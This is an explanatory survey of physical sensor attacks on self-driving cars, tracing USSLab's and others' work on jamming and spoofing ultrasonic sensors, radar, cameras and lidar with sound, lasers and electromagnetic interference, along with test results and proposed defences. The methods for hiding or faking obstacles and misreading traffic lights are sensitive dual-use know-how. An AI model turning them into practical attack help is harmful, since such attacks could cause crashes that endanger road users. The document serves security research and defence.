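# Xiaoyu Ji and USSLab on Sensor Attacks against Self-Driving Cars

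## How car sensors can be deceived, and the 2016 tests on a Tesla

Xiaoyu Ji is a security researcher at Zhejiang University in China. He studies how sound, light and radio waves sent from a distance can make a device's sensors give false readings, and self-driving cars are among his main subjects. According to *Xiaoyu Ji 0001*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, he earned his doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He works in the Ubiquitous System Security Lab (USSLab), part of Zhejiang's college of electrical engineering, and supervises doctoral students, such as Qinhong Jiang, with Wenyuan Xu and Chen Yan.

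USSLab published an early study of car sensors in 2016, but Ji was not involved. The project's web page, *Securing Sensors of Self-Driving Vehicles*, lists its members as Xu, Yan, Weibin Jia and Jianhao Liu; Liu worked at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. Ji joined this line of research soon afterwards. USSLab's *Peer-reviewed Conference Papers and Journal Papers* lists him as corresponding author of a 2018 journal article on ultrasonic sensors, written with the same four colleagues.

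### From sensor to driving decision

A car senses its surroundings mainly with ultrasonic sensors, radar, cameras and lidar. Ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers emit sound too high for people to hear. They detect obstacles within about two metres, which suits parking. Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long. It has a range of up to 250 metres and works in darkness and bad weather, but its resolution is low. Cameras emit nothing and need light, but they record colour, so they can be used to read signs and signals. Lidar scans the scene with laser light and uses the reflections to produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud. It works in darkness, but some weather interferes with it.

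Software then uses these readings to drive the car. An object detector, which is a trained model, finds and labels the cars, people and signs in camera images or lidar data. Other programs track each object, predict where it will go, plan a path and control the steering and brakes. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced how an error at the first stage can affect the later ones. A parking aid needs fewer stages because it can act on a distance reading alone.

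A sensor attack falsifies a sensor's output by manipulating the physical quantity it measures or interfering with its circuits, without touching the vehicle or breaking into its software. Earlier car hackers had mostly attacked the car's internal network and wireless links. The two basic forms of sensor attack are jamming and spoofing. Jamming overwhelms the real signal with a stronger one, so the sensor cannot measure. Spoofing sends a false signal that the sensor cannot distinguish from a real one, so it gives a false reading.

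### Distance from echoes

An ultrasonic sensor emits a short pulse and times the first echo. The distance follows from

d = 0.5 × t × c

where t is the time until the echo arrives and c is the speed of sound in air, about 340 metres per second. The factor of one half is there because the sound travels out and back. An echo from an obstacle 2 metres away returns after 4 / 340 seconds, or about 12 milliseconds. If a false pulse reaches the sensor after only 6 milliseconds, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.006 × 340, about 1 metre, and the obstacle seems to be half as far away as it is. The sensor disregards the real echo that follows, since only the nearest obstacle matters for parking. A false pulse on its own can therefore shorten the reading but not lengthen it. To push an obstacle further away, an attacker has to suppress the real echo as well.

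Radar cannot use the same method because radio waves travel at about 300 million metres per second, so the echo from a car 150 metres ahead returns in one millionth of a second. Many car radars instead transmit continuously while raising their frequency at a steady rate, a technique called frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW). By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. If the frequency rises by m hertz per second and the echo returns after t seconds, the two signals differ by f = m × t, which the radar can easily measure by mixing them. The distance is then 0.5 × c × f / m, where c is now the speed of light. An object's motion also shifts the frequency (the Doppler effect), and the radar separates the two effects by using frequency ramps of different steepness. To spoof such a radar, an attacker has to imitate the ramp and match its timing to within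 a tiny fraction of a second.

### The ultrasonic tests

Yan, Xu and Liu tested these principles in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) and presented the results at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They believed nobody had yet attacked automotive ultrasonic sensors or radar in practice. Their main target was a Tesla Model S, which had twelve ultrasonic sensors, one radar and one forward-looking camera.

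They began in the laboratory with eight models of ultrasonic sensor. Without jamming, each detected the obstacle in front of it. Under jamming, some reported zero distance, meaning an obstacle within 10 centimetres, and others reported maximum distance, meaning no obstacle. The readings differed because the sensors used two different methods to tell echoes from noise. The first compares incoming sound with a fixed threshold. Jamming noise crosses that threshold as soon as the sensor's own vibration has died down after a pulse, so the sensor registers the noise as an echo from something very close. The second method raises the threshold in loud surroundings to ignore background noise. Continuous jamming raises it above the strength of the real echo, so the sensor no longer detects the obstacle.

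A reading of zero distance would stop a car for no reason, while a reading of maximum distance lets it drive on. In the slides for the talk, Liu, Yan and Xu presented the choice between them as an open design question. All four cars they tested, an Audi Q3, a Volkswagen Tiguan, a Ford Fiesta and the Tesla, used maximum distance, so they did not detect the obstacle and sounded no alarm. An attack that makes a real object go undetected is called a hiding attack. The sensors failed in this more dangerous way because of noise suppression, which makes them more reliable on ordinary streets.

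When a person is driving, jamming the sensors means the driver gets no warning. The Tesla could also park itself and, in "summon" mode, drive with nobody inside. When the researchers jammed it in these modes, it ignored obstacles and ran into them. In one demonstration the car hit and disabled the jammer. Jamming worked from 10 metres away against parking assistance, which only informs the driver, but against self-parking and summon it worked from 20 centimetres with the weaker of two signal sources and from 1 metre with the stronger. Yan and colleagues had not tried to maximise the power and expected that a determined attacker could reach further.

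Spoofing gave less consistent results than jamming. A false pulse has to arrive after the sensor finishes transmitting and before the first real echo, a window of under 12 milliseconds in a cycle of 100 milliseconds or more, and cars vary the length of the cycle. Most attempts only disturbed the reading at random, but some made it swing between near and far or hover around one value. Spoofing could also make the display show an obstacle when none was in range, which is called a creating attack.

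The team also hid people and objects without transmitting anything, by putting them behind sound-absorbing foam. The foam absorbed most of the echo, so the sensors failed to detect them, as they had under jamming. The team also tried cancelling the echo with an inverted copy of the sound, as noise-cancelling headphones do, but only in preliminary experiments.

### Radar and cameras

For the radar test, the researchers drove the Tesla towards a cart loaded with their equipment until the dashboard showed the cart as a car. They stopped 2 to 3 metres away and switched on the jammer. A radar registers an echo only if it is well above the electrical noise, typically four to ten times as powerful, and the jamming raised the noise until the echo fell below that threshold. The displayed car vanished at once and came back when the jamming ended. Yan and colleagues repeated this many times with different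 jamming signals, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on and off, and got the same result each time. With Autopilot on, the attack worked over a wider range of distances and angles. They suspected that Autopilot changes the detection threshold when it tracks objects, but did not test this.

The spoofing result was much weaker. The Tesla's radar transmits for only a small part of each cycle, and the team did not expect to hit that slot precisely. While varying their signal, they "happened to observe" the displayed car's distance changing periodically, but they had not made an object appear at a distance they chose.

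The researchers tested cameras on a bench rather than on a moving car, with the camera one metre from a calibration board. A bright LED washed out the middle of the picture when aimed at the board, and the whole picture when aimed into the lens. A laser had almost no effect when aimed at the board, but blinded the camera for about three seconds when aimed into the lens. A few seconds of laser light from within half a metre permanently damaged the image chip. Infrared LEDs had no effect, which the researchers attributed to good filters in the camera. They measured the damage to the images but did not test how it would affect object detection or driving decisions.

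The study did not include lidar because Tesla did not use it and the team wanted sensors already common on the road. Jonathan Petit, a scientist at the company Security Innovation, had attacked lidar the year before. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars could be vulnerable to hacking* (2015) describes how he used laser pulses to make lidar detect a car, a wall or a pedestrian that wasn't there.

### Would the car have crashed?

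Petit called the new work interesting and good, but said the team had more to do to find out whether the car would actually collide with something. "You can't yet say the Autopilot doesn't work," he told the magazine Wired, as quoted in Business Insider's *Hackers show it's possible to 'overwhelm' Tesla's sensors* (2016). This criticism goes too far for the parking tests, in which the car did hit obstacles, but it is right about the radar tests. In those, an icon disappeared from the dashboard of a stationary car, which doesn't show that the car would fail to brake. Nobody had seen how Autopilot would respond at speed with its camera still working.

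The researchers did not dispute the gap. Xu explained in Forbes that their equipment stood directly in front of the test car, and they feared that the Tesla would speed up and destroy it. She thought a well-aimed jammer could hide the cars ahead at high speed, and the team put the possible range of a radar attack at up to 20 metres, compared with 2 to 3 metres in the reported test. She also conceded that only a highly motivated attacker with a large budget would try, because the radar equipment had cost about three times as much as the car. Jalopnik's *Hackers Show That Tesla Autonomous Sensors Can Be Fooled* noted that at driving speed the jammer would also have to travel in front of the target car.

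Tesla received the findings in March 2016. It told Forbes that it had not managed to reproduce any real-world case that put drivers at risk, and that it would not update its cars in response. Yan, however, told Business Insider that the company was looking into ways to reduce the problem.

### Radar and ultrasonic attacks since 2016

Later researchers worked on two weaknesses in the radar work, the poor control over spoofing and the position of the attacker. *Who is in Control?* (2020) moved the transmitters to the side of the road and targeted the victim vehicle's driving decisions. The attackers had to know the radar's type and signal pattern beforehand. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio-based sensing, the team tested scenarios including emergency braking and lane changes on an autonomous Lincoln MKZ.

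That survey credits the 2016 study with the first experimental attacks on car radar. It also lists fake targets among the results, but the original paper reports only a displayed car whose distance wavered. The survey tabulates seven studies of transmitted-signal attacks from 2016 to 2023 and marks only two as tested on a vehicle, the Tesla study and the one on the Lincoln. It also describes mmSpoof, a device that alters the victim radar's own signal and reflects it back, which avoids the timing problem that Yan and colleagues could not solve. mmSpoof worked against commercial car radars from more than 100 metres.

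MadRadar, a system built by researchers at Duke University, estimates an unknown radar's settings while the radar is running, so the attacker doesn't need to know them in advance. It can then create false objects, hide real ones or make them seem to change course. According to the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *MadRadar* (2026), all but one of the earlier spoofing attacks had assumed that the attacker knew the settings. The 2025 survey classes MadRadar as a laboratory simulation, but Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* describes demonstrations on real radars in cars moving at road speed. If the university's account is right, the radar part of Petit's challenge is half met, because the false readings survive motion but don't by themselves show that an attack can cause a crash.

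Zhang and colleagues give reasons for caution about the other half. Radio signals weaken with distance, a hiding attack has to saturate the victim's radar, and an attacker who wants an object to appear to move must send false signals without a break. In the paths they traced from radar spoofing to a collision or needless braking, the error affects the car's driving only when the car relies on radar alone. Some of the newest work has been tested only in simulation. In *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Liyang Xiao, Ce Zhou and Qiben Yan of Michigan State University placed simulated fake objects at chosen angles and distances with average errors of 2.67 degrees and 0.45 metres.

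Car radars can also blind one another without an attacker. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) models dense motorway traffic in which every car has a radar. Radars with different settings mostly raise each other's noise and shorten their range, much as a weak jammer would. Radars with similar settings are the greater concern, and the study estimates how often they would blind each other. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to make radars resistant to outside signals even if they think deliberate jamming is unlikely.

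Ultrasonic sensors have had less attention in recent work, but research on them continues. *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment and Experimental Validation of Automotive Ultrasonic Sensors* (2026) describes the physical attacks as extensively studied and analyses risk under the car industry's cybersecurity standards. The 2016 attacks sent ultrasound to ultrasonic sensors and radio waves to radar, but USSLab has since moved towards signals that a sensor was never meant to receive. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025), a review by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues with Ji as corresponding author, collects attacks that cross from one kind of signal to another, such as sound that makes the tiny mechanical parts of a motion sensor vibrate.

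## Attacks on cameras with sound and laser light

In USSLab's 2016 tests, bright light blinded a camera but did not make it show anything false. Spoofing a camera is harder than jamming it, because the attacker has to change the picture so that a detector finds a particular object or colour in it. Two later USSLab studies did this, one by blurring the picture with sound and the other by adding a coloured stripe with a laser.

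### How sound blurs a picture

Many cameras have an image stabiliser to reduce the blur caused by moving while taking a picture. Inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) measure the camera's movement, and the stabiliser shifts the lens or the image sensor the opposite way, or corrects the picture in software. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji (the first author), Cheng, Kevin Fu of the University of Michigan and other colleagues attacked these inertial sensors.

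A miniature inertial sensor contains a tiny mass that shifts when the device moves, and its circuits measure the shift. Sound close to the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate even when the camera is still, an effect called resonance. The circuits sample the vibration at fixed intervals, and at certain frequencies the samples look like a slow or steady movement, much as a spinning wheel can seem to stand still on film. The stabiliser then compensates for this false movement and blurs an otherwise sharp picture. Researchers had already controlled accelerometers and gyroscopes with sound. Ji and colleagues traced how the error passes through the stabiliser and affects the object detector.

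The kind of blur depends on the false movement. A sideways movement smears the whole picture in one direction, a forward or backward movement smears it towards or away from the centre, and a rotation smears it along arcs. For rotation, the relation is

blur angle = rotation rate × exposure time

Suppose the gyroscope falsely reports 0.5 radians per second and the exposure lasts 1/30 second. The picture turns through 0.5 / 30, or about 0.017 radians (roughly one degree). A pixel 500 pixels from the centre of rotation then smears over 500 × 0.017, or about 8 pixels, while a pixel at the centre stays sharp. With an exposure of 1/1000 second, common in bright daylight, the same false rotation would smear the outer pixel by only a quarter of a pixel. Short exposures therefore give a camera some protection.

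### Finding a blur that misleads the detector

In a preliminary test, the team blurred road pictures with Photoshop filters. A detector that had found a car with a confidence of 0.997 no longer found it under a medium blur. In another picture, it labelled an empty patch as a person, a boat or a car, depending on the direction and strength of the blur, although a human would see none of these there.

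An attacker who wants to cause a particular error has to find the right blur. Ji and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the detector's inner workings but can see its output, which consists of a box around each object, a label and confidence scores. The attacker simulates different blurs on a clear picture of the scene and chooses which to test with a search method called Bayesian optimisation. It uses the scores from blurs already tested to estimate which untried blur is most promising, and updates the estimate after each test.

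The search's objective depends on the attack. To hide a car, the search lowers the car's score below the detection threshold. To create a car, it raises the score for "car" in a place that doesn't overlap with any real object. To alter an object, it raises the score for the wrong label at the object's location. In each case it also favours weaker blur, which is easier to produce with sound.

### Results in simulation and on the road

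The team simulated the attacks on 400 driving pictures with five detectors, including the one in Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source self-driving software. For the road test, they mounted a Samsung smartphone in an Audi Q3 to stand in for the car's camera and placed a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres from it. They drove through the city at 20 to 30 kilometres per hour and recorded 12 five-second videos, one for each type of attack in each of four scenes. They ran all 1,800 frames through one of the detectors. The success rate is the share of attempts that worked in the simulation, and the share of frames in which the attack worked in the road test.

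| Attack | Simulation, any of a set of results | Simulation, one chosen result | Road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | – | 100% | 98.3% |
| Creating | 87.9% | 17–46% | 43.7% |
| Altering | 95.1% | 17–34% | 43.1% |

The road rates for creating and altering objects are about half the simulated rates, but the two sets of figures measure different things. For the simulated 87.9%, the researchers counted the creation of any of six objects: a person, car, truck, bus, traffic light or stop sign. For the 95.1%, they counted any change between objects that matter for driving and objects that don't. On the road, they chose one result in advance, such as creating a truck or turning a car into a bus. When they did the same in simulation, the average rates were between 17% and 46%, depending on the detector and the collection of pictures. The road results are therefore about as good as the comparable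 simulated results, or better.

They are based on few recordings, however. The success rate for creating an object ranged from 17.1% for a truck in one scene to 75.7% for a bus in another, and the rate for altering one ranged from 15.0% to 81.4%. Hiding an object is easier because any blur that damages its appearance enough will work.

The larger uncertainty is whether the attack applies to cars at all. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the attack end to end on a real autonomous vehicle's built-in camera, and wrote that "it's not clear what products today are at risk". The attack depends on a stabiliser with inertial sensors. They say autonomous vehicles commonly have one, but they cite only a page about Honeywell's inertial measurement units. Their model also assumes a perfect stabiliser, and real ones are more complicated.

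The attack's range is also limited. The team could make the gyroscope read 0.5 radians per second from 1.1 metres away, but greater distances require more power. Speech and white noise had little effect on the sensor even at the same volume as the attack, so ordinary noise in a car is unlikely to cause the same fault.

The team suggested soundproofing the inertial sensors, filtering false signals out of the circuits and using a microphone to detect an attack. A second stabilisation step could remove blur using only the picture. Training detectors to withstand blurred pictures might help, but could make them less reliable overall. Combining the camera with other sensors would force an attacker to deceive several sensors at once. The team did not test any of these defences.

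### Later work with sound

*Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (Cheng, Ji and colleagues, 2024) is a journal extension of the study, with Wenjun Zhu and Shibo Zhang as new co-authors. Zhu and Zhang had also worked with Ji on a way to make the attack more selective.

In the 2021 simulations, blur alone made the detector report a stop sign that wasn't there in only 0.5% to 16.5% of attempts. *TPatch* (2023), by Zhu, Ji and colleagues, therefore combines blur with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to mislead a detector. An ordinary patch affects every passing car, so someone is likely to notice it. The team trained its patch to cause an error only under a certain kind of blur, which the attacker produces with sound in one chosen car.

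They tested the patch on a small autonomous vehicle with a smartphone as its camera, mostly at 5 kilometres per hour, and sent the sound from up to about 6 metres away. They measured success over the best run of 150 consecutive frames, about five seconds of video, a generous measure. The patch hid a real stop sign in 100% of those frames and created a false one in 86.4% when used against the detector it was designed for. The rate for creating a sign fell to 64.2% with other detectors.

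Similar blur without a patch hid the stop sign in only 3.3% of frames. So the near-perfect hiding rate in the 2021 road test, which used people and cars and chose a blur for each scene, does not hold for every object and blur. Filtering the pictures before detection stopped the patch only when the filter was strong enough to impair normal detection too. Zhu and colleagues tested what the detector found but not how a car would respond.

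Sound can also disturb a camera that has no stabiliser. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, shook a webcam with low, mostly audible tones. They think its lightweight, movable autofocus lens made the webcam sensitive to vibration. At the worst frequencies, the share of detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 fell by nearly 10%, a far weaker effect than in the 2021 study. They argue that low tones travel further than ultrasound, but they had fixed the webcam to the loudspeaker, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack works from a distance.

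### A laser stripe across a traffic light

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the picture row by row. A continuous laser beam affects every row, but a brief pulse affects only the rows collecting light at that moment, leaving a coloured stripe across the picture. A longer pulse makes a wider stripe, and the timing of the pulse determines how high up the stripe appears.

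In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used such stripes to make software misread the colour of a traffic light. Chen Yan was the first author and Ji was the corresponding author. Two other groups exploited rolling shutters at about the same time. One flashed the light that fell on an object, and the other shone a blue laser into the camera to hide objects.

Software usually locates a traffic light first and then determines its colour. If the stripe prevents it from locating the light, the attack is less useful, because a self-driving car can tell from its map that a light is missing and slow down. The stripe must therefore change the apparent colour while leaving the light detectable. Yan and colleagues tried stripes of many widths and positions. Detection was barely affected when the stripe covered the whole light, but it became much less reliable when an edge of the stripe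 cut across the light, probably because this broke up the light's outline. Very wide stripes also disrupted detection, and a laser that was too strong turned the affected area white.

The team first added simulated stripes to street pictures, choosing the best settings for each traffic light. Apollo classified 18.2% of the red lights as green and 34.4% of the green lights as red. The team then shone real lasers into five stationary cameras facing an experimental traffic light with lamps half the normal diameter. One camera had the sensor believed to be in Tesla's cars, and the others included two dashcams and a smartphone. The team ran the resulting pictures through Apollo and an open-source system built for a competition.

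The tests varied the light's distance, position and angle, and the success rate is the share of these arrangements in which the software gave the colour the attacker wanted. The Tesla-type camera was the most vulnerable. Red-to-green attacks on it succeeded in 30% of cases and green-to-red attacks in 86.25%, averaged over the two systems. Across all five cameras, the paper gives averages of 20.5% for red-to-green and 45.0% for green-to-red, although the green-to-red figures in its table average about 54%.

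Red-to-green attacks are more dangerous than green-to-red attacks because they can send a car into crossing traffic instead of making it stop for no reason. Yan and colleagues do not fully explain why red-to-green attacks were harder, but one of their measurements suggests a reason. A red laser turned a green light red over a continuous range of power, while a green laser turned a red light green only at scattered power levels, so small changes in the amount of light reaching the camera could ruin a red-to-green attack. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in a separate simulated search more combinations of settings worked for green lasers than for red ones.

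### The laser test on a moving vehicle

The researchers first put the laser inside a moving vehicle to find out whether the attack would last while the scene was changing. It misled Apollo over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 runs, for more than a second in the best cases. They then aimed the laser by hand from the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the vehicle, while it drove at up to 20 kilometres per hour in a closed area. They kept the beam on the camera in 77 of 88 runs. Red turned to green in 16 of 38 runs (42.1%), but green turned to red in only 9 of 50 (18%), so the order of the two success rates also reversed. The researchers blamed unsteady aim for the lower overall success rate and did not explain the reversal.

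They replayed their best results in a driving simulator running Apollo to see how a car would respond. The simulated car began to brake or move less than half a second after the light seemed to change. In some runs it drove through a red light and hit other traffic, or stopped in the middle of the junction. The simulation shows that a false colour can cause a crash if it lasts long enough, but it does not measure how often an attacker could achieve this on a real road. An attacker who cannot see the camera's pictures cannot predict exactly where the stripe will fall.

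Yan and colleagues proposed two changes to the rolling shutter. A camera could expose its rows in random order, which would scatter the coloured rows over the picture instead of leaving them together in a stripe. Alternatively, it could start each frame at a random row, so the stripe would move from frame to frame and cover the traffic light only occasionally. The team simulated the random order on a picture but did not build a camera with either design.

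### Electromagnetic interference

Radio waves can produce stripes without any light entering the lens. For almost a decade, owners of phones and small computer cameras had reported unexplained purple bands in their pictures. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) traced them to the link that carries the picture from the image sensor to the processor. On the sensor, rows of blue and green colour filters alternate with rows of green and red ones. Interference can corrupt a row in transit, and the processor discards it. The rows below each move up one place, so the processor reads green values as red or blue and that part of the picture turns purple. If another row is lost further down, the colours below it return to normal, leaving a purple stripe between the two missing rows.

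Jiang and colleagues produced stripes in eight cameras from up to 30 centimetres away. In tests with driving pictures on a monitor, the attack succeeded against one object detector in 98.5% of cases, where success meant that at least one object disappeared, appeared or changed its label. Attacks on a chosen object worked only in a few examples under ideal conditions. The team also misled a detector that used pictures from a dashcam inside a car, but only after attaching a small transmitter to the back of the dashcam, so a real attacker would first need access to the car. They recommended shielding the link, handling lost rows properly and checking pictures for sudden changes in colour.

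Researchers have since extended electromagnetic interference attacks to other parts of the camera. In *GhostShot* (2025), Ren, Jiang and colleagues, including Xiaoyu Ji, manipulated pictures from cameras with CCD sensors, which are more common in professional and scientific equipment than in consumer products. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), Youqian Zhang, Xinyu Ji and colleagues targeted the analogue circuits of image sensors. Xinyu Ji, of Hong Kong Polytechnic University, is not Xiaoyu Ji. *CamPI* (2026) describes a way to add stripes to pictures through a camera's power supply.

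## Attacks on lidar with lasers and radio-frequency interference

USSLab has attacked lidar, as it has cameras, with laser light and electromagnetic interference. Lidar measures distance instead of colour, so a successful attack changes where objects seem to be or whether they appear at all.

### How a lidar places its points

A lidar fires a laser pulse in a known direction and calculates distance from the time the reflection takes to return. An ultrasonic sensor does the same with sound. The direction and distance give one point. A spinning head or a small moving mirror then points the beam in the next direction, and the points from a full scan form the point cloud.

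The reflection from a wall 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. If the lidar accepts a false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds later, the point moves back by 0.5 × 100 ns × 300,000,000 m/s, or 15 metres, and the wall appears to be 45 metres away. A false pulse 100 nanoseconds early would put it at 15 metres. The direction doesn't change in either case, because a false return can only move a point along the ray on which the lidar fired.

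Lidars on self-driving cars usually keep only the strongest return on each ray, as Yang, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* (2022). A strong enough false pulse can therefore replace the real reflection even if it arrives later, which makes an obstacle appear further away. A later false pulse alone would not have this effect on a parking sensor.

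### Point clouds that no laser can produce

Researchers already knew that a few extra points in the right places can mislead an object detector. Much of the earlier work placed these points freely in a digital point cloud. A real lidar fires along a limited set of rays and records at most one point on each, so it cannot report two points on the same ray or a point between rays. Many attacks that succeeded in simulation were therefore physically impossible.

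Yang and colleagues, with Ji as corresponding author, built this limit into the search for misleading points. Their program starts with random points on real rays. It keeps each point on its ray and repeatedly adjusts only the distances, each time making the change that most affects the detector's output. To hide an object, the program adds points above the object, where it cannot block them. To create a false object, the program adds points in an empty stretch of road 10 metres ahead. The attacker may use fewer than 100 points, all within 10 degrees horizontally.

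The team tested the method on recorded street scenes with two detectors, PointPillars and SECOND. It hid every pedestrian and cyclist and 84% of cars from PointPillars, but only about half of each from SECOND. Creating false pedestrians and cyclists worked better against SECOND, which reported them in 99% of scenes, while PointPillars reported false pedestrians in 22% and false cyclists in 42%. False cars were difficult to create with both detectors, at 18% and 29%.

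Yang and colleagues suspect that PointPillars is easy to blind because it divides space into vertical columns, which puts points above a pedestrian in the same column as the pedestrian, but they had no firm explanation for the differences. They simulated the attack without firing a laser at a lidar, and the simulated attacker had to know the detector's inner workings and the point cloud the victim was receiving.

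### PLA-LiDAR: drawing shapes with a laser

Jin, Ji and colleagues (2023) injected such points physically in *PLA-LiDAR*. Their device detects the victim lidar's laser pulses and uses them to determine where the lidar is in its scanning cycle. If the lidar repeats the same sequence, the device can predict when each ray will fire. It then sends one pulse for each point in the desired shape. The point's direction determines which firing the pulse must follow, and the point's distance determines the delay.

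The device could inject up to 4,200 points, 20 times as many as in earlier work. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that faking a convincing car close ahead takes about 2,000 points. An attacker can therefore draw the whole car, and no longer has to find a weakness in the detector that makes it accept a 200-point fragment as a car.

Jin and colleagues tested four attacks on two commercial lidars and three detectors. "Naive hiding" needs no search for weaknesses, and "record-based creating" works from a recorded point cloud. The other two, optimisation-based hiding and creating, search for effective points within the limits of the lidar and the laser. *Continuous Frame Attack Demos*, a page of videos that appears to come from the project, shows a pedestrian and a cyclist disappearing because their points have moved into a false "wall" 60 metres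 away, further off than they are. Other videos show a false pedestrian 5 metres ahead, and both effects continue while the lidar is moving.

The attack had a short range, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues listed as at most 15 metres in their 2025 paper *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They also noted that the attacking team aimed the laser by hand and that, in the moving test, attacker and victim travelled side by side at the same speed.

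### PhantomLiDAR: interference inside the device

A laser attack enters a lidar through the part meant to receive light. Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) showed that an electromagnetic field could also disturb the circuits that time the reflections. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), again including Ji, extended this to other parts of the device and found three points of entry.

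The lidar's receiving circuit carries a weak electrical signal from each reflection. Interference added to this signal shifts its peak, so the lidar measures the wrong time. In most tests the resulting distance error was at most about 10 centimetres. Stronger interference can swamp the signal so that the lidar no longer detects the reflection. If the attacker shapes the interference into pulses and synchronises them with the scan, the lidar registers them as reflections and reports false points.

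The monitoring sensors check the lidar's temperature and supply voltage. Under attack, a lidar at about 40 °C reported temperatures between −200 and 150 °C, and its fault-detection system then treated some or all of the points as invalid. The researchers distinguished this effect from an overloaded receiver by slowly reducing the interference. The missing points came back gradually with some signals, as the receiver recovered, but all at once with others, as they would when a fault warning clears.

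The beam-steering parts include an optical encoder that measures the motor's speed. A lidar that stops turning could hold its laser on someone's eye, so it shuts down when it detects a serious speed fault. During the attack, the reported speed fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute and the lidar switched itself off. It stayed off after the interference stopped, until someone restarted it. The team disturbed the same type of encoder in a separate test, which supports, but does not quite prove, the explanation that interference with the encoder caused the shutdown.

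Manufacturers shield lidars and test them for electromagnetic compatibility, the ability to work properly amid ordinary interference. This did not stop the attack, because the wires and circuit tracks inside still act as small antennas. Passing a test shows only that a device tolerates the interference used in it, but an attacker can look for a signal to which a particular model is sensitive and send it from close by. Jin and colleagues suggested updating the standards, along with better shielding, filters and circuits that cancel interference common to two wires.

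They tried the attack on five lidars from 30 centimetres away. They counted a point as removed if it vanished or moved by more than a metre.

| Lidar | Scanning | Distance errors | Points removed | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Spinning | Yes | All | Yes |
| RS-16 | Spinning | Yes | All | No |
| RS-Bpearl | Spinning | No | Some | No |
| RS-M1 | Moving mirror | Yes | Some | Yes |
| RS-M1P | Moving mirror | Yes | Some | No |

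The small distance errors did little harm. When the team added errors of up to 10 centimetres to recorded driving data, five detectors kept more than 92% of their normal average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections. Shutting down the lidar is far more serious, but the attack worked at a distance of only 30 centimetres on the VLP-16 and 50 centimetres on the RS-M1. The researchers imagine an attacker holding an antenna near a car stopped at a red light.

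Removing points worked from further away. On campus roads, the team hid a parked car from a detector that used a VLP-16 lidar. The attack worked from any side within 1.5 metres of the lidar, and from at most 5.5 metres away. The team then drove the lidar at less than 10 kilometres per hour and tried to hide the attacker's own car. The detector missed that car in 87.2% of sampled frames (436 of 500) when the attacker followed the victim, and in 83.5% (167 of 200) when the attacker stood at the roadside, within 4 metres, while the victim turned.

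### What each route gives an attacker

A laser lets the attacker work from a distance and choose the shape of a false object, but the attacker has to keep a narrow beam on a small moving target. In the PhantomLiDAR tests, interference still hid the car when the antenna pointed up to 35 degrees to one side. It could also produce more than 16,500 false points in a ring around the VLP-16. Earlier laser attacks produced at most 3,000 at the same rotation speed, in a sector of less than 35 degrees. Jin and colleagues also used interference to draw a pedestrian, which shows that the electromagnetic method allows some control over shape, but they had to follow the lidar's scanning cycle, as in a laser attack.

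Hiding objects and shutting the lidar down require no such synchronisation, and they also avoid countermeasures that inspect the incoming light. A lidar can reject light of the wrong colour, or pulses that do not match its own, but neither check helps if a false temperature reading makes it discard genuine points. Shielding can keep out radio waves but not laser attacks, because a lidar has to admit laser light to work.

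### Do the attacks work on newer lidars?

Sato and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan, raised the most important objection to this research in 2023. Nearly every earlier laser attack had used one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. They assembled nine models and found that the VLP-16 was the only one into which they could inject a shape of their choice. Three features protected the others:

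- **Simultaneous firing.** The lidar sends out several pulses at once, so one false pulse moves several points to the same distance. On the VLP-32c, another older model, false points always came in pairs.
- **Timing randomisation.** The lidar varies the interval between pulses, and an attacker cannot predict the next one. The variation gave false points a typical error of 1.5 metres on the Helios and 110 metres on the Pixell.
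- **Pulse fingerprinting.** The lidar sends pulses in a pattern and accepts only reflections that match it. The XT32 seems to use pairs of pulses with a varying gap. Random pulses sometimes matched by chance, but produced only 113 false points.

Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another. In simulation, randomisation still reduced the average success rate of attacks that create a false car from 80–100% to 16–34%, depending on the detector. An attack succeeded if the detector reported any object overlapping the false car's position. However, when PointPillars was trained on nuScenes, a different collection of driving scenes, it reported the false car every time despite randomisation.

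Hiding objects remained possible because it does not require precise timing. Sato and colleagues jammed the lidar with pulses that came faster than its own, so a false pulse was likely to arrive whenever its receiver was active. This scattered the real points to random distances. Outdoors, the jamming hid five parked cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo at 40 kilometres per hour hit a stationary car in all ten runs when the jamming began 18 metres away. This happened with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the newer Helios, but there were no collisions with the XT32, which uses fingerprinting.

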